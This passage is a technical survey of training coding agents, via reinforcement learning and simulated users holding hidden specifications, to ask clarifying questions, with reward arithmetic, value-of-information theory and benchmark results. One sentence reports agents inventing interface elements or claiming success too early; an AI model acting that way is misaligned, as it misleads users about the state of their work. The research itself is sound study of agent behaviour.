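# Simulated users that answer clarifying questions in reinforcement learning for code

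## What a simulated user with a hidden specification is

A simulated user is a language model, or sometimes a simple script, that plays a person who wants a piece of software. Researchers use simulated users to train coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code. The agent gets an incomplete request, called the vague prompt. The simulated user has a complete description of the wanted code, called the hidden specification, and uses it to answer the agent's questions. After the agent submits its code, hidden tests, which are programs the agent cannot see, check whether the code meets the specification. The purpose is to teach the agent to ask about details missing from a request instead of guessing them.

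Agents solve fewer tasks when they have to guess at missing information. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used a language model to remove information from bug reports in real software projects, and an agent's success rate over 700 cases fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Yet in *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that models almost never asked the user a question unless explicitly told to interact, even when the request lacked nearly everything. Models from early 2026 did somewhat better, but *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) found that they still did not ask about most of the gaps in software tasks. Prompting methods can also produce too many questions; according to *CONTRA* (2026), many are unnecessary when ClarifyGPT asks about points where several sampled programs behave differently.

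### Why complete tasks give no reason to ask

Much of an agent's skill comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a program or a judge scores the attempt with a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's policy, its learned way of choosing what to do next, to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. For code, the reward usually comes from tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of how it trained its reasoning models, describes running solutions to programming problems against a fixed suite of test cases.

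If every training prompt already contains everything the tests check, asking a question can't raise the reward. In most such training there is also nobody to answer, and an attempt that ends in a question fails because it contains no code. The reward therefore gives the agent no reason to ask at best, and discourages asking at worst. Occasional gaps in supposedly complete tasks do little to encourage asking because, as Trinh and colleagues point out, an agent that silently guesses right scores exactly as well as one that would have asked.

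The remedy is to remove details from the tasks and provide someone who can supply them. People could do this in principle, but it would take too much time. DeepSeek trained one of its models, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. If each attempt included one question and a person spent thirty seconds on each answer, the answers would take about 44,000 hours, or about 22 years of full-time work for one person. Much of that work would be repetitive, because the algorithm needs many attempts at the same task (16 in DeepSeek's case) and the same detail would be missing each time. The attempts would also have to pause until the answers arrived.

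Runs that train agents to ask have so far been smaller. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, used settings that come to at most about 100,000 attempts, and they still judged it infeasible to collect the training signal from people. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, tested an assistant for image generation with 76 people in 456 sessions, which is a respectable number for a study with human participants but fewer than the attempts in one of DeepSeek's 10,400 steps. Simulated users therefore take the place of people in training, an idea that Pranav M R and colleagues trace to early work on dialogue systems.

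### One training episode

An episode begins with a full task. The example in this and the following sections is a function that cleans a list of customer records, each with a name, an email address and a date. Under the hidden specification, two records are duplicates if their emails match ignoring case, and the function keeps the newest. One hidden test passes in records for Ana@example.com and ana@example.com and checks that only one comes back. Another checks that the remaining record has the later date.

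The next step is to make the request vague. Sun and colleagues have a language model rewrite the precise prompt so that it keeps the same intent but only part of the information. Pranav M R and colleagues use a more methodical process. A model splits the specification into single details and weights each by importance. The method then randomly removes some of them, important ones more often, and another model writes the rest as a natural request. The number of removed details varies from task to task so that the agent can't learn to ask a fixed number of questions. In the example, both details are removed, and the agent receives "remove duplicate records".

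Prompts made this way differ somewhat from real ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally vague bug reports contained more code snippets, error messages, links and half-finished sentences than the shortened reports in *Ambig-SWE*. A real person who forgets to say how to match the records might still paste in three of them, and an agent could learn something from those.

The agent reads the prompt, may look through the existing code, and chooses between writing the function and asking a question. In many setups, asking is a tool call, like running a command. Say the agent asks when two records count as duplicates. The simulated user checks the specification and replies that the emails must match, ignoring case. The agent then asks which record to keep and learns that it is the newest. The agent can also ask questions partway through the work. Trinh and colleagues built tasks whose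 gaps mostly surface at that stage. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database but only 11% from the task description alone.

Then the agent writes the function and submits it, and the hidden tests run. The simplest reward is all or nothing. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for short Python functions, each with ten hidden tests. In the duplicate-records task, the reward is 1 if the function passes both checks and 0 otherwise. Comparing whole records and keeping the first one is a sensible guess, but an agent that does this gets 0.

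The last step is the update of the policy. Many of these experiments use group-relative training, whose best-known algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization); DAPO is a later variant. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the others. With $G$ attempts and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the score of attempt $i$, called its advantage, is

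$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Take eight attempts at the duplicate-records task. In two of them the agent asks both questions and passes; in six it guesses and fails. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the text that the agent produced in the passing attempts more probable, questions included, and the text of the failing attempts less probable, with limits on how far a single update can move the policy. Sun and colleagues leave the simulated user's replies out of this calculation, since the agent didn't write them.

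In its basic form, the formula gives one advantage to a whole attempt, so if the agent asks a pointless question on its way to a passing solution, that question becomes more probable along with the useful ones. If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) associates this limitation with tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. An agent that never asks questions will fail every attempt at a task that depends on a detail it cannot guess, so training will not change its behavior. Training therefore needs either an agent that already asks occasionally or a reward that encourages it to start.

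### Four questions about duplicate records

Most of the questions an agent could ask about "remove duplicate records" are not worth asking. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues sort questions by comparing them with the full and vague versions of the task. A question is answerable if the information is in the full version but not the vague one, unanswerable if it is in neither, and redundant if the vague version already contains it. They also discuss generic questions, which any user can answer but which do little to guide the answer.

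| The agent's question | Kind | What a simulated user can reply |
|---|---|---|
| When do two records count as duplicates? | Good: answerable, and the tests depend on it | When their emails match, ignoring case |
| Any other details? | Generic: aimed at no particular gap | Anything from nothing to the whole specification |
| Should the function remove the duplicates or only flag them? | Redundant: the prompt already asks for removal | Remove them |
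| Which index does the database keep on the email column? | Unanswerable: not in the specification | That it doesn't have this information |

A busy person will often give no useful answer to a generic clarifying question. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that a cooperative simulated user, however, tends to respond by revealing the next part of the hidden goal. This makes generic questions seem more useful during training than they often are with real people.

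A question is "unanswerable" if the specification doesn't contain the answer, even if a person could give one. Suppose the agent asks what to do with records that have no email. A good engineer would ask this, and whoever wanted the function could answer immediately. But the specification doesn't cover the case, so the simulated user has no answer, and a judge that follows these definitions counts the question as bad. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that the full text is only a proxy, and that real users may know more or less than it contains.

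### Clear, ambiguous and impossible tasks

Whether the agent should ask depends on the task. A task is clear if the prompt already contains what the tests check, as in "remove records whose emails match ignoring case, and keep the newest". The agent should then just write the function. A task is ambiguous if the prompt leaves something out and an answer from the user would settle it, as with "remove duplicate records". Asking helps here unless the agent guesses the missing details correctly, which it sometimes will when there are only two. A task is impossible if no answer from the user would make it solvable. For example, the records might have no dates, so that no function could find the newest, or the tests might also check that the list is sorted, which neither the prompt nor the specification mentions.

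A task can still be solvable when its request contains a contradiction. In Trinh and colleagues' tasks, 22% of the gaps are contradictory instructions, 42% are missing details and 36% are ambiguous requests. One of their database questions asks for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric, which the user can resolve by saying which was meant. They run two checks on each task to make sure that success depends on asking. Reference models that can't ask questions may solve it at most 5% of the time, which rules out clear tasks and lucky guesses. When models are given all the answers in advance, at least one must come close to a 90% pass rate, which rules out impossible tasks.

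Training sets without such filters mix clear, ambiguous and impossible tasks, which matters once each question carries a penalty that is subtracted from the reward. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 and the agent asks one question in four of its eight attempts. On a clear task, all eight attempts pass, the rewards are 0.9 with a question and 1 without, and the formula gives advantages of −1 and +1, which correctly teaches the agent not to ask. On an impossible task, all eight fail, the rewards are −0.1 and 0 (if the setup allows negative rewards), and the advantages are again −1 and +1. A smaller penalty gives the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation scales the difference back up. But the impossible task may have opened with the same request as an ambiguous one, such as "remove duplicate records", so the agent also learns not to ask when that request is ambiguous.

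### Where the setups differ

Experiments under this general description vary a lot, and their results are hard to compare without knowing how.

Simulated users differ in what they are shown. In *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user gets the full fault report plus the locations of the files that need changing, which it may give out on request. Zhou and colleagues show it the reference code and tell it to explain without writing code. In *LHAW* (2026), it receives the full task, the vague prompt and a list of exactly what was removed. *ClarEval* (2026) uses a lookup table instead of a free-form model, so if the agent asks about order, the reply is "Sort it descending." Trinh and colleagues combine the two approaches by using a language model to match each question against a register of known gaps and return either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". A lookup table gives every agent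 the same answer, but a sensible question in unexpected words may not match any entry. A model that can see the reference code can understand almost any wording, but it could also reveal far more information.

Setups also differ in who scores the questions. Zhou and colleagues train a second model that can see the reference code to score each of the agent's turns, including its questions. This model learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, one of which ended with a higher reward, so its scores are ultimately based on the finished code. Sun and colleagues have the simulated user rate how much effort each answer took. For their analysis of answerable questions, Vijayvargiya and colleagues use a judge that reads both versions of the task. GPT-5 serves as both the judge and the simulated user, so any blind spot it has affects both the answers and the grades.

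The simulated user may be present during training or only in recordings. Sun and colleagues use a live one, so the agent can try a new question and see the reply. For their programming tasks, Zhou and colleagues train on 15,000 recorded conversations because they say live collaboration with people would be costly. A language model plays the person in those recordings, and an agent trained on them never sees the reply to a question that wasn't asked. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) combines the two approaches by building a live simulated user from recorded sessions of real people. A model lists each request a person made and the circumstances that prompted it, such as a failing test, and the simulated user makes that request only when those circumstances arise again.

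Finally, setups differ in how they limit or score questions. Some have no penalty for asking and only cap the length of the conversation, at ten rounds in the case of Zhou and colleagues. Pranav M R and colleagues train with simulated users who may run out of patience at a point the assistant cannot predict, so an unimportant question may be the last one it gets to ask. Trinh and colleagues add 0.3 to the reward for a question that addresses a real gap and subtract 0.1 for one that is irrelevant or repeated. Sun and colleagues subtract more for questions that are harder for the user to answer.

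## Theory: when a question is worth its price

Whether a penalty of 0.1 per question is too high or too low depends on how much the questions help. To work this out, researchers describe the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of sequential decisions in which some relevant facts are hidden.

Zhou and colleagues model collaboration on code as an episode with a hidden specification, $\theta$, that stays the same throughout. At every turn the agent sees only the conversation so far and either asks a question or submits its code. The reward is all-or-nothing and comes at the end. Asking changes neither the specification nor the tests, so a question can raise the reward only by leading to better code.

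The model also needs a rule for how the user replies. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) starts from a game in which a user and an assistant share one goal, and turns it into a POMDP by fixing the user's behavior. The best policy then depends on that behavior. In training, the user is simulated, so even a perfectly trained agent is optimal only for people who answer as the simulated user does.

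### The value of a question

The agent doesn't know $\theta$, but it has a belief $b$, which gives each possible specification a probability. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define the value of acting immediately as

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a)$$

where $a$ is a final action and $U(\theta, a)$ is how well it suits the specification. With all-or-nothing tests, $V(b)$ is the probability that the agent's best guess passes. A question $q$ may receive various answers $y$, each of which would change the belief to some $b_y$. The value of the question is the average value of acting after the answer, minus the value of acting now:

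$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

If each question has a price $\lambda$, the agent should ask the question with the highest $\text{VoI}(q)$ if that value exceeds $\lambda$, and otherwise write the code.

Suppose a user asks an agent to "remove duplicate records" (the numbers here are invented). The agent thinks "duplicates" is equally likely to mean records that share an email address or records that match in every field. It would pass the tests 80% of the time if it knew which was meant, and it passes 40% of the time by guessing. If the simulated user can answer only half of such questions, asking raises the probability of success from 0.4 to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The question is therefore worth asking at any price below 0.2, its break-even price.

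The agent could also ask which record to keep. But it has seen that other functions in the project keep the newest one, so an answer would raise its chance of success by only 0.05. The user answers half of such questions, so the expected gain is 0.025. With a penalty of 0.1 for asking, the agent loses 0.075 on average, even though the prompt really doesn't specify which record to keep.

| Price | Net value of asking what counts as a duplicate | Net value of asking which record to keep |
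|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.2 | +0.025 |
| 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.075 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.275 |

Valuing questions one at a time can go wrong when the code needs several answers at once. Suppose the agent needs two details and has a 10% chance of guessing each. It succeeds 1% of the time with no answers, 10% with one and 100% with two. The first answer alone is worth 0.09, so an agent following the formula would not ask for it at a price of 0.1. Asking both questions would gain 0.99 for a total price of 0.2. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limitation. Reinforcement learning on whole episodes avoids the problem because the final reward reflects both answers together, but only if the agent asks both questions in some attempts.

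### Can an answer do harm?

Leaving its price aside, asking a question should never make the expected outcome worse. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a version of this well-known result. An agent can always ignore the answer, so its best option can't be worse on average than it was before asking. The proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and picks the best action from a set that stays the same after the answer. The agent gains nothing from asking if it would write the same code whatever the answer.

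The last assumption often fails once work has started. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the missing information at set points in a task. On repair tasks from real software projects, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.56 when the prompt left out a constraint and 0.81 when the prompt was complete. It was still 0.81 when agents received the constraint a tenth of the way through, but only 0.68 when they received it at 90%. On a set of tool-use tasks, agents that learned of a missing data source at 90% did worse than agents that never learned of it (0.25 against 0.33). The samples are small, with only 18 code tasks, but the results fit the paper's model, in which an answer is worth at most its value at the start times the share of work that doesn't yet depend on the missing detail. A question's break-even price therefore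 falls as the agent works.

### What different prices teach

If there is no penalty for asking, every question that might help is worth asking, and useless questions don't lower the reward. In *AskWise* (2026), which deals with turning requests into database queries, a policy that never asked gave 580 wrong answers in 1,920 episodes. A policy that asked everything gave none, but it asked 6,076 irrelevant questions, more than three per episode. Several more selective policies gave no wrong answers and asked no irrelevant questions. Under a reward for correct answers alone, they would score the same as the policy that asked everything.

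If the price is too high, the agent learns to guess. At a price of 0.3, it should not ask what counts as a duplicate, although that question could double its chance of success. Whether a price is too high also depends on the size of the reward. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, train a shopping assistant to identify which item a customer means, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a price of 0.1 per question. The difference between right and wrong is 2, so a question is worth asking if it raises accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. With rewards of 1 and 0, it would have to raise accuracy by more than 10 points.

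A flat price also ignores how much work a question takes to answer. "Should I keep the newest record?" takes a second. "Which fields can differ between two records for the same customer?" might take an hour of searching the database, but both questions have the same price. An agent trained this way has an incentive to pack as much as it can into each question. Sun and colleagues let the price depend on the user's effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the user and the agent a word budget per message. The price is zero within the budget and rises to 1 at twice the budget. Word counts are easy to measure, but they would not capture the time a user spends searching the database.

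Unlike a price, a cap on turns lets the agent ask questions without penalty until it reaches the limit, after which it can't ask any more. Under Zhou and colleagues' limit of ten rounds, an agent that needs to learn two details has no reason to be selective. If the limit were one question, the agent would have to choose the more useful one, but it would still have no reason to skip it on a task where it already knew enough. A price discourages questions on easy tasks while allowing many on a task that needs them. A cap is still useful for stopping an untrained agent from asking forever. Khebour and Krishnaswamy use both a price and a cap of three questions. Of their 11,082 training episodes, only 15 need more than three questions, and no number of questions could resolve another 47.

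### When every attempt asks, or none does

A well-chosen price can still have no effect in group-relative training, which only compares attempts at the same task. Suppose every attempt in a group asks $k$ questions, and let $s_i$ be 1 if attempt $i$ passes and 0 if it fails. Its reward is $r_i = s_i - k\lambda$, and its distance from the group's mean is

$$r_i - \text{mean}(r) = (s_i - k\lambda) - (\text{mean}(s) - k\lambda) = s_i - \text{mean}(s)$$

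If every attempt at a task asks a question at the same price, the price cancels out when the attempts' rewards are compared. If some of these attempts pass and others fail, the agent learns from the difference, but not whether asking was worth it. If all of them pass, every advantage is zero, as it is when no attempt asks and all of them fail.

*ExTra* (2026) proves that in such groups, only a separate penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, if the setup has one, still has an effect. The problem is hard to notice because loss and accuracy curves can look stable while it happens, as *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. According to *Why2Speak* (2026), learning would be most valuable when every attempt makes the same wrong decision about whether to intervene, yet these cases contribute little or nothing to training.

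An agent that rarely asks questions will produce many groups in which no attempt includes one. If it asks in 2% of attempts, only about 15% of groups of eight will include a question. The attempt that asks must also get a useful answer and pass the tests before asking looks better than guessing.

One remedy is to teach the agent to ask questions first and apply reinforcement learning afterwards. *AgentAsk* (2025) starts by training its model on examples of when, whom and what to ask. However, Khebour and Krishnaswamy explain that imitation alone treats an unnecessary question and a wrong answer as equally serious mistakes, so the agent behaves the same way whatever the price of a question. An agent that starts well can also get worse during reinforcement learning. In one of their five GRPO runs, the agent asked as many questions as needed at first, but by the end it stopped after one question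 in 84% of the episodes that needed at least two.

Their alternative is to try both asking and answering from the same point. At each step of 150 training episodes, they copy the environment and play it out twice with an immediate answer and twice with a question followed by an answer. The difference in average reward directly estimates the question's net value, and it doesn't depend on whether the agent would have asked. They use these estimates to train a small component that chooses between asking and answering, then improve it with reinforcement learning. The final component did at least as well as imitation, with a reward of 0.940 against 0.938. The setting is easier than coding, since the agent gets a list of the possible items and a script answers every valid question exactly.

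A small bonus for asking may not be enough to teach an agent to ask. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports an experiment in which tool-using agents received a bonus of 0.1 for moves such as requesting missing information, but the bonus was too sparse for them to learn those moves.

### Questions on impossible tasks

If no code can pass the tests, $V(b)$ is zero before and after any answer, so asking a question only reduces the agent's reward by the question's price. Learning that the task is impossible could still be useful, but only if the agent can do something worthwhile with that knowledge.

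Suppose there is a 30% chance that the task is impossible, and that the agent succeeds 80% of the time if it isn't. Working code earns a reward of 1. Reporting a problem earns 0.5 if the task is impossible and nothing otherwise. Without asking, the agent should write the code, for an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If a question reveals whether the task is possible, the agent can write code when it is and report the problem when it isn't, which raises the expected reward to 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. The question is therefore worth 0.15. Its value drops to zero if reports earn nothing, or if the simulated user can't reveal the problem, for example because it replies "I don't have this information" whether the task is impossible or the specification merely leaves out a detail.

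The reward for reporting that a task is impossible must not be too high either. If a correct report earned as much as working code, an agent with a 20% chance of solving a hard task should report it as impossible whenever it estimated the chance of impossibility at more than one in six.

Some published benchmarks include tasks of this kind, but the closest examples involve operating apps and tools rather than writing software to a specification. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, including ones that act by writing code, on everyday apps such as shopping and music services. In some tasks the original goal can't be met, perhaps because a shirt is out of stock in the requested size. If the agent says so, the simulated user offers an alternative, and the tests check the revised goal. This rewards the agent for raising the problem, but the alternative makes the task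 solvable. *STT-Arena* (2026) includes tasks with no acceptable solution, which the agent passes only by recognising this and telling the user. In similar situations, *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) found that agents sometimes invented interface elements or reported success too early, even though they could have messaged the user.

Training sets tend to leave out impossible tasks. If no question can resolve an episode, Khebour and Krishnaswamy remove it from training but keep it for evaluation. Trinh and colleagues' checks exclude impossible tasks altogether. Leaving these tasks out of training keeps them from discouraging the agent from asking questions, but it also gives the agent no practice in reporting a problem.

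### Estimating the value without training

An agent can also estimate the value of a question while it works, without any training. In Dong and colleagues' method, a language model estimates the probabilities of different user intentions, generates possible replies to each question and estimates how much each would help. They tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. In a mix of animal guessing and medical diagnosis with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it beat the best of several tuned alternatives when the penalty per question was 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05. At 0.10, it scored 1.38 against the best alternative's 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. With accurate estimates, the method should not do worse than never asking, because it can choose not to ask. The model's estimates of how much its questions would help were probably too high.

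Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a similar method on ambiguous factual questions and on household tasks in a simulated kitchen. In the kitchen, without any example users to learn from, it satisfied about half of the user's preferences, nearly the same as an agent that always asked, with one eleventh as many questions. They also compared it with a version that tries only to reduce uncertainty about what the user wants, even when that wouldn't change the answer. On the factual questions, with a small Llama model, that version asked up to nine questions per conversation and gave slightly worse answers than the original, which asked five or six.

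A question's value is easier to judge in coding because an agent can run programs to see whether a choice matters. If the programs it would write under two different answers behave identically, asking the question gains nothing. *CONTRA* uses evidence from running code, along with checks on meaning, to find choices that matter, and reports that this selects questions more accurately with four coding agents. It leaves the effect on developers' effort to future work.

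Most of these calculations treat the agent's first submission as final, but a real user can say that it kept the wrong record. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed such corrections, their method needed fewer questions and corrections combined than the number of questions it had asked without them. In the duplicate-records example, it may be better to guess first if a correction takes the user no more effort than answering a question. Training that ends at submission therefore tends to overstate the value of asking, at least where mistakes are easy to fix.

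### Nobody knows the user's price

This analysis assumes that the price reflects how much a question burdens the user. Dong and colleagues set the same price for every question, which they call a simplification because measuring people's mental effort is an open research problem. The burden also varies between people and from moment to moment. In the example, asking what counts as a duplicate is worth 0.2, so the agent should ask a user for whom the burden of an interruption is 0.05, but not one for whom it is 0.3. A policy trained at a fixed price of 0.1 would ask both users.

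A method that calculates a question's value as it runs can use a different price for each user, but someone still has to set that price. Describing the user in words may work as a rough substitute for a number. In *LHAW*, the instructions to Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the user either as a supervisor waiting to answer questions or as an executive whose time was more costly. The model completed 64.9% of the task checkpoints with the supervisor and 56% with the executive, but it gained more per question with the executive (0.13 percentage points, compared with 0.09).

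## Experiments that test questioning without training

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) described a way to make a language model ask about unclear programming requests, and much of the later work builds on this method or competes with it. The method prompts GPT-4 or ChatGPT, runs the programs it gets back and prompts again, without training the model. The other experiments in this section don't train an agent either. They can show whether answers help an agent and whether it asks for them, but they don't reward it for asking.

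### How ClarifyGPT decides to ask

ClarifyGPT gets a few difficult test inputs from the model and makes many more through small random changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The model then writes several programs for the same request, and ClarifyGPT runs them on these inputs. If the outputs are identical, it treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs. Otherwise, it treats the request as ambiguous.

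For an ambiguous request, ClarifyGPT groups the programs by their outputs and gives the model one program from each group. The model identifies how these programs differ and writes questions about the differences. In one of the paper's examples, the request was to sort a list of elements, and the question was whether the order should be ascending or descending. ClarifyGPT then appends the questions and answers to the original request, and the model writes the final program.

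Disagreement between programs can reveal ambiguity without training data, but it is not always reliable. *CONTRA* points out that programs can disagree about a clear request because one of them has a bug. They can also agree on the same wrong guess. If every program for "remove duplicate records" compares whole records and keeps the first one, ClarifyGPT asks no question, even if the user wanted to match emails and keep the newest.

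### A simulated user that reads the tests

Mu and colleagues used two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP-sanitized (427), and a version of each with many more tests. They didn't remove any details from the problems. Many of the MBPP problems are vague anyway, averaging under 15 words, and GPT-4's programs gave different outputs on 140 of them.

The simulated user has no fuller specification, so it gets the benchmark's test cases, which pair example inputs with expected outputs. A language model reads the request, the questions and the tests, and infers the answers. For example, if a test's input is 3, 1, 2 and its expected output is 1, 2, 3, the model can answer that the numbers should be sorted in ascending order. The benchmark also uses these tests to judge whether the final program is correct, so the answers can leak details of the tests into the code.

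With this simulated user, GPT-4's average pass rate over the four test sets rose from 68.02% to 75.75%, and ChatGPT's rose from 58.55% to 67.22%. The gains were similar when ten people answered the questions for part of the benchmark. GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool that asks questions about every request, reached only 69.94% with GPT-4.

Most of the gain depended on worked examples in the prompts, which Mu and colleagues wrote for the first three problems of each benchmark. Without examples, ClarifyGPT reached 68.59% with GPT-4, barely more than GPT-4 alone. A method that reasoned step by step without asking questions also had three examples and reached 69.78%, so the examples alone can't explain the whole gain. They could have improved the questions, the simulated user's answers or the final code, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

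### Ambig-SWE: vague reports from real projects

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues moved the test from short functions to real software. They started with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects. Human annotators had judged these issues sufficiently clear. The researchers then told GPT-4o to summarize each issue so abstractly that an agent could not solve the problem from the summary.

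They compared three conditions:

- **Full:** the agent gets the original issue and the developers' discussion of it, and cannot ask questions.
- **Hidden:** the agent gets only the summary, and cannot ask questions.
- **Interaction:** the agent gets the summary and can question a simulated user. GPT-4o plays the user and holds the issue, the discussion and a list of the files that need changing.

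All six models solved more issues in the Interaction condition than in the Hidden one, by up to 74%. This gain is relative, so a 74% gain would take an agent that solved 20 issues out of 100 without asking to about 35. No model did as well as in the Full condition. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full result, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Success depended on more than getting the answers. By one measure, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 obtained almost exactly the same amount of information from the user, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%.

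The gain is little evidence of whether agents know when to ask, because their instructions stated that the user had helpful hidden details and required them to ask. Qwen 3 Coder still tended to skip the questions, so the researchers had to add a phase in which it could only ask questions. The simulated user also knew which files to change, while agents in the Full condition had to find them themselves. Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the issues for which it obtained file locations and 37.9% of the others. The issues in the first group may have been easier to begin with, but many people who report a bug couldn't name the file.

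A separate experiment tested whether agents could tell when to ask questions. Each agent received either the complete issue or a vague summary of it, and could choose whether to ask. An agent that always asked, or never did, would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 89% of the time when the instructions stressed asking, and 74% of the time when they were neutral. Under the neutral instructions, it asked no questions on 44% of the vague issues. Sonnet 3.5 reached 84% at best, and none of the other four models exceeded 69%. With moderate encouragement, Llama 3.1 asked questions on 95% of the complete issues. DeepSeek-V2 asked less often the more the instructions encouraged it. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, so group-relative training would have no questions to reinforce.

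These are poor results for an easy version of the problem, in which the summaries look very different from the complete issues. However, the experiment is a little unfair to agents that ask later, because it counts only questions in the first three turns. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that the Claude Sonnet models did well by exploring the code first and then asking only about what they couldn't find there.

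### Scripts and annotated answers

A free-form model like the one in *Ambig-SWE* may give different answers from one run to the next. Other benchmarks fix the answers in advance.

*ClarEval* uses a simulated user that follows a fixed script. Its 750 problems come from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems. GPT-4o wrote three vague versions of each problem, one with the goal removed, one with technical constraints removed and one with a precise term replaced by a vague one, for a total of 2,250 tasks. Three engineers reviewed the tasks, and about 12% were rewritten or thrown out.

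GPT5-Coder did best of the eleven agents tested, recovering 95.1% of the missing constraints after an average of 1.49 turns. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64.3% and took 2.40 turns. GPT5-Coder tended to ask several questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked one and identified the next gap only after getting an answer. Counting turns favors asking several questions at once, even though a message with five questions can be more work for the user than two short messages. The average also covers only the constraints that an agent recovered, so Aider, a code-editing tool running GPT-5, averaged only 1.58 turns although it missed about 60% of the constraints.

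For *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two PhD students deleted one to three details from each of 419 LiveCodeBench problems, without adding or rewriting anything. For each deletion, they wrote a question and took its answer from the deleted text. When the agent asks a question, GPT-4o checks three times whether it matches one of the written questions, and the majority result is used. If there is a match, the agent gets that question's answer; otherwise, it gets a standard reply that nothing about this point is ambiguous. GPT-4o's matches agreed closely with human judges' matches (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement).

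| Source of the answers | Gain in control | Loss in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form model | Its instructions restrict it to a fixed body of information | It is always available and cooperative, and may know more than a real user |
| Fixed script | Every agent gets the same reply on the same topic | It has no useful reply on a topic that nobody foresaw |
| Human-annotated questions and answers | People check that each answer fills a particular gap | It denies that anything is unclear if a question isn't on the list |

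The standard reply in *ClarifyCodeBench* can mislead an agent that asks a sensible question the annotators didn't think of. The agent is told that there is no ambiguity, and it might take this as approval of its plan. The reply "I don't have that information", used in *Ambig-SWE*, at least doesn't imply that there is no ambiguity.

Human annotation doesn't guarantee that a deleted detail is really missing, either. In one of the paper's examples, a stack starts with 100 cards and goes through at most 100 steps, each of which adds or removes a card. The annotators deleted a sentence that says there is always a card to remove, but an agent can work this out, since 100 steps can't remove more than 100 cards. The model's program failed because it started with an empty stack, which contradicts the part of the task that remained. The benchmark still counts this as a failure to ask.

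Even so, a few doubtful annotations can't explain why the models missed so many questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per task, and 0.24 when it could reason at length first. GPT-5 asked 0.70. When a task had two gaps, even the best model asked about both only 8% of the time. Fang and colleagues also found that agents missed some kinds of gap more than others. Three of the five models they compared asked about every missing detail of numerical precision, but none asked about more than 12.5% of the missing rules for comparing items, such as how to break a tie. Which of two duplicate records to keep is a similar question.

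How much an agent can gain from asking depends heavily on how much information the researchers removed from the problems. On *ClarEval*, GPT-4o passed 89% of the problems with the missing information supplied and 9% without it. On *ClarifyCodeBench*, it passed 35.0% of the complete problems and 27.2% of the vague ones, which it was allowed to ask about. The complete problems in *ClarifyCodeBench* are much harder, but removing information lowers the pass rate less.

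### Users who don't know what they need

All these simulated users know or can work out the answer to every question that matters. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 recorded sessions between people and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from the project itself.

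One benchmark simulates a user who understands only part of the problem. In one example, the user asks for a function that retries failed payments. According to the request logs, some payments that seemed to fail had gone through, so a simple retry charges customers twice. The user learns this only after the agent has delivered its work, so a clarifying question about double charges wouldn't help much, but checking the logs would. The success rates of eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were 53 to 67 percentage points lower when they received the user's partial instruction instead of the full requirements.

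### Better questions, slightly better code

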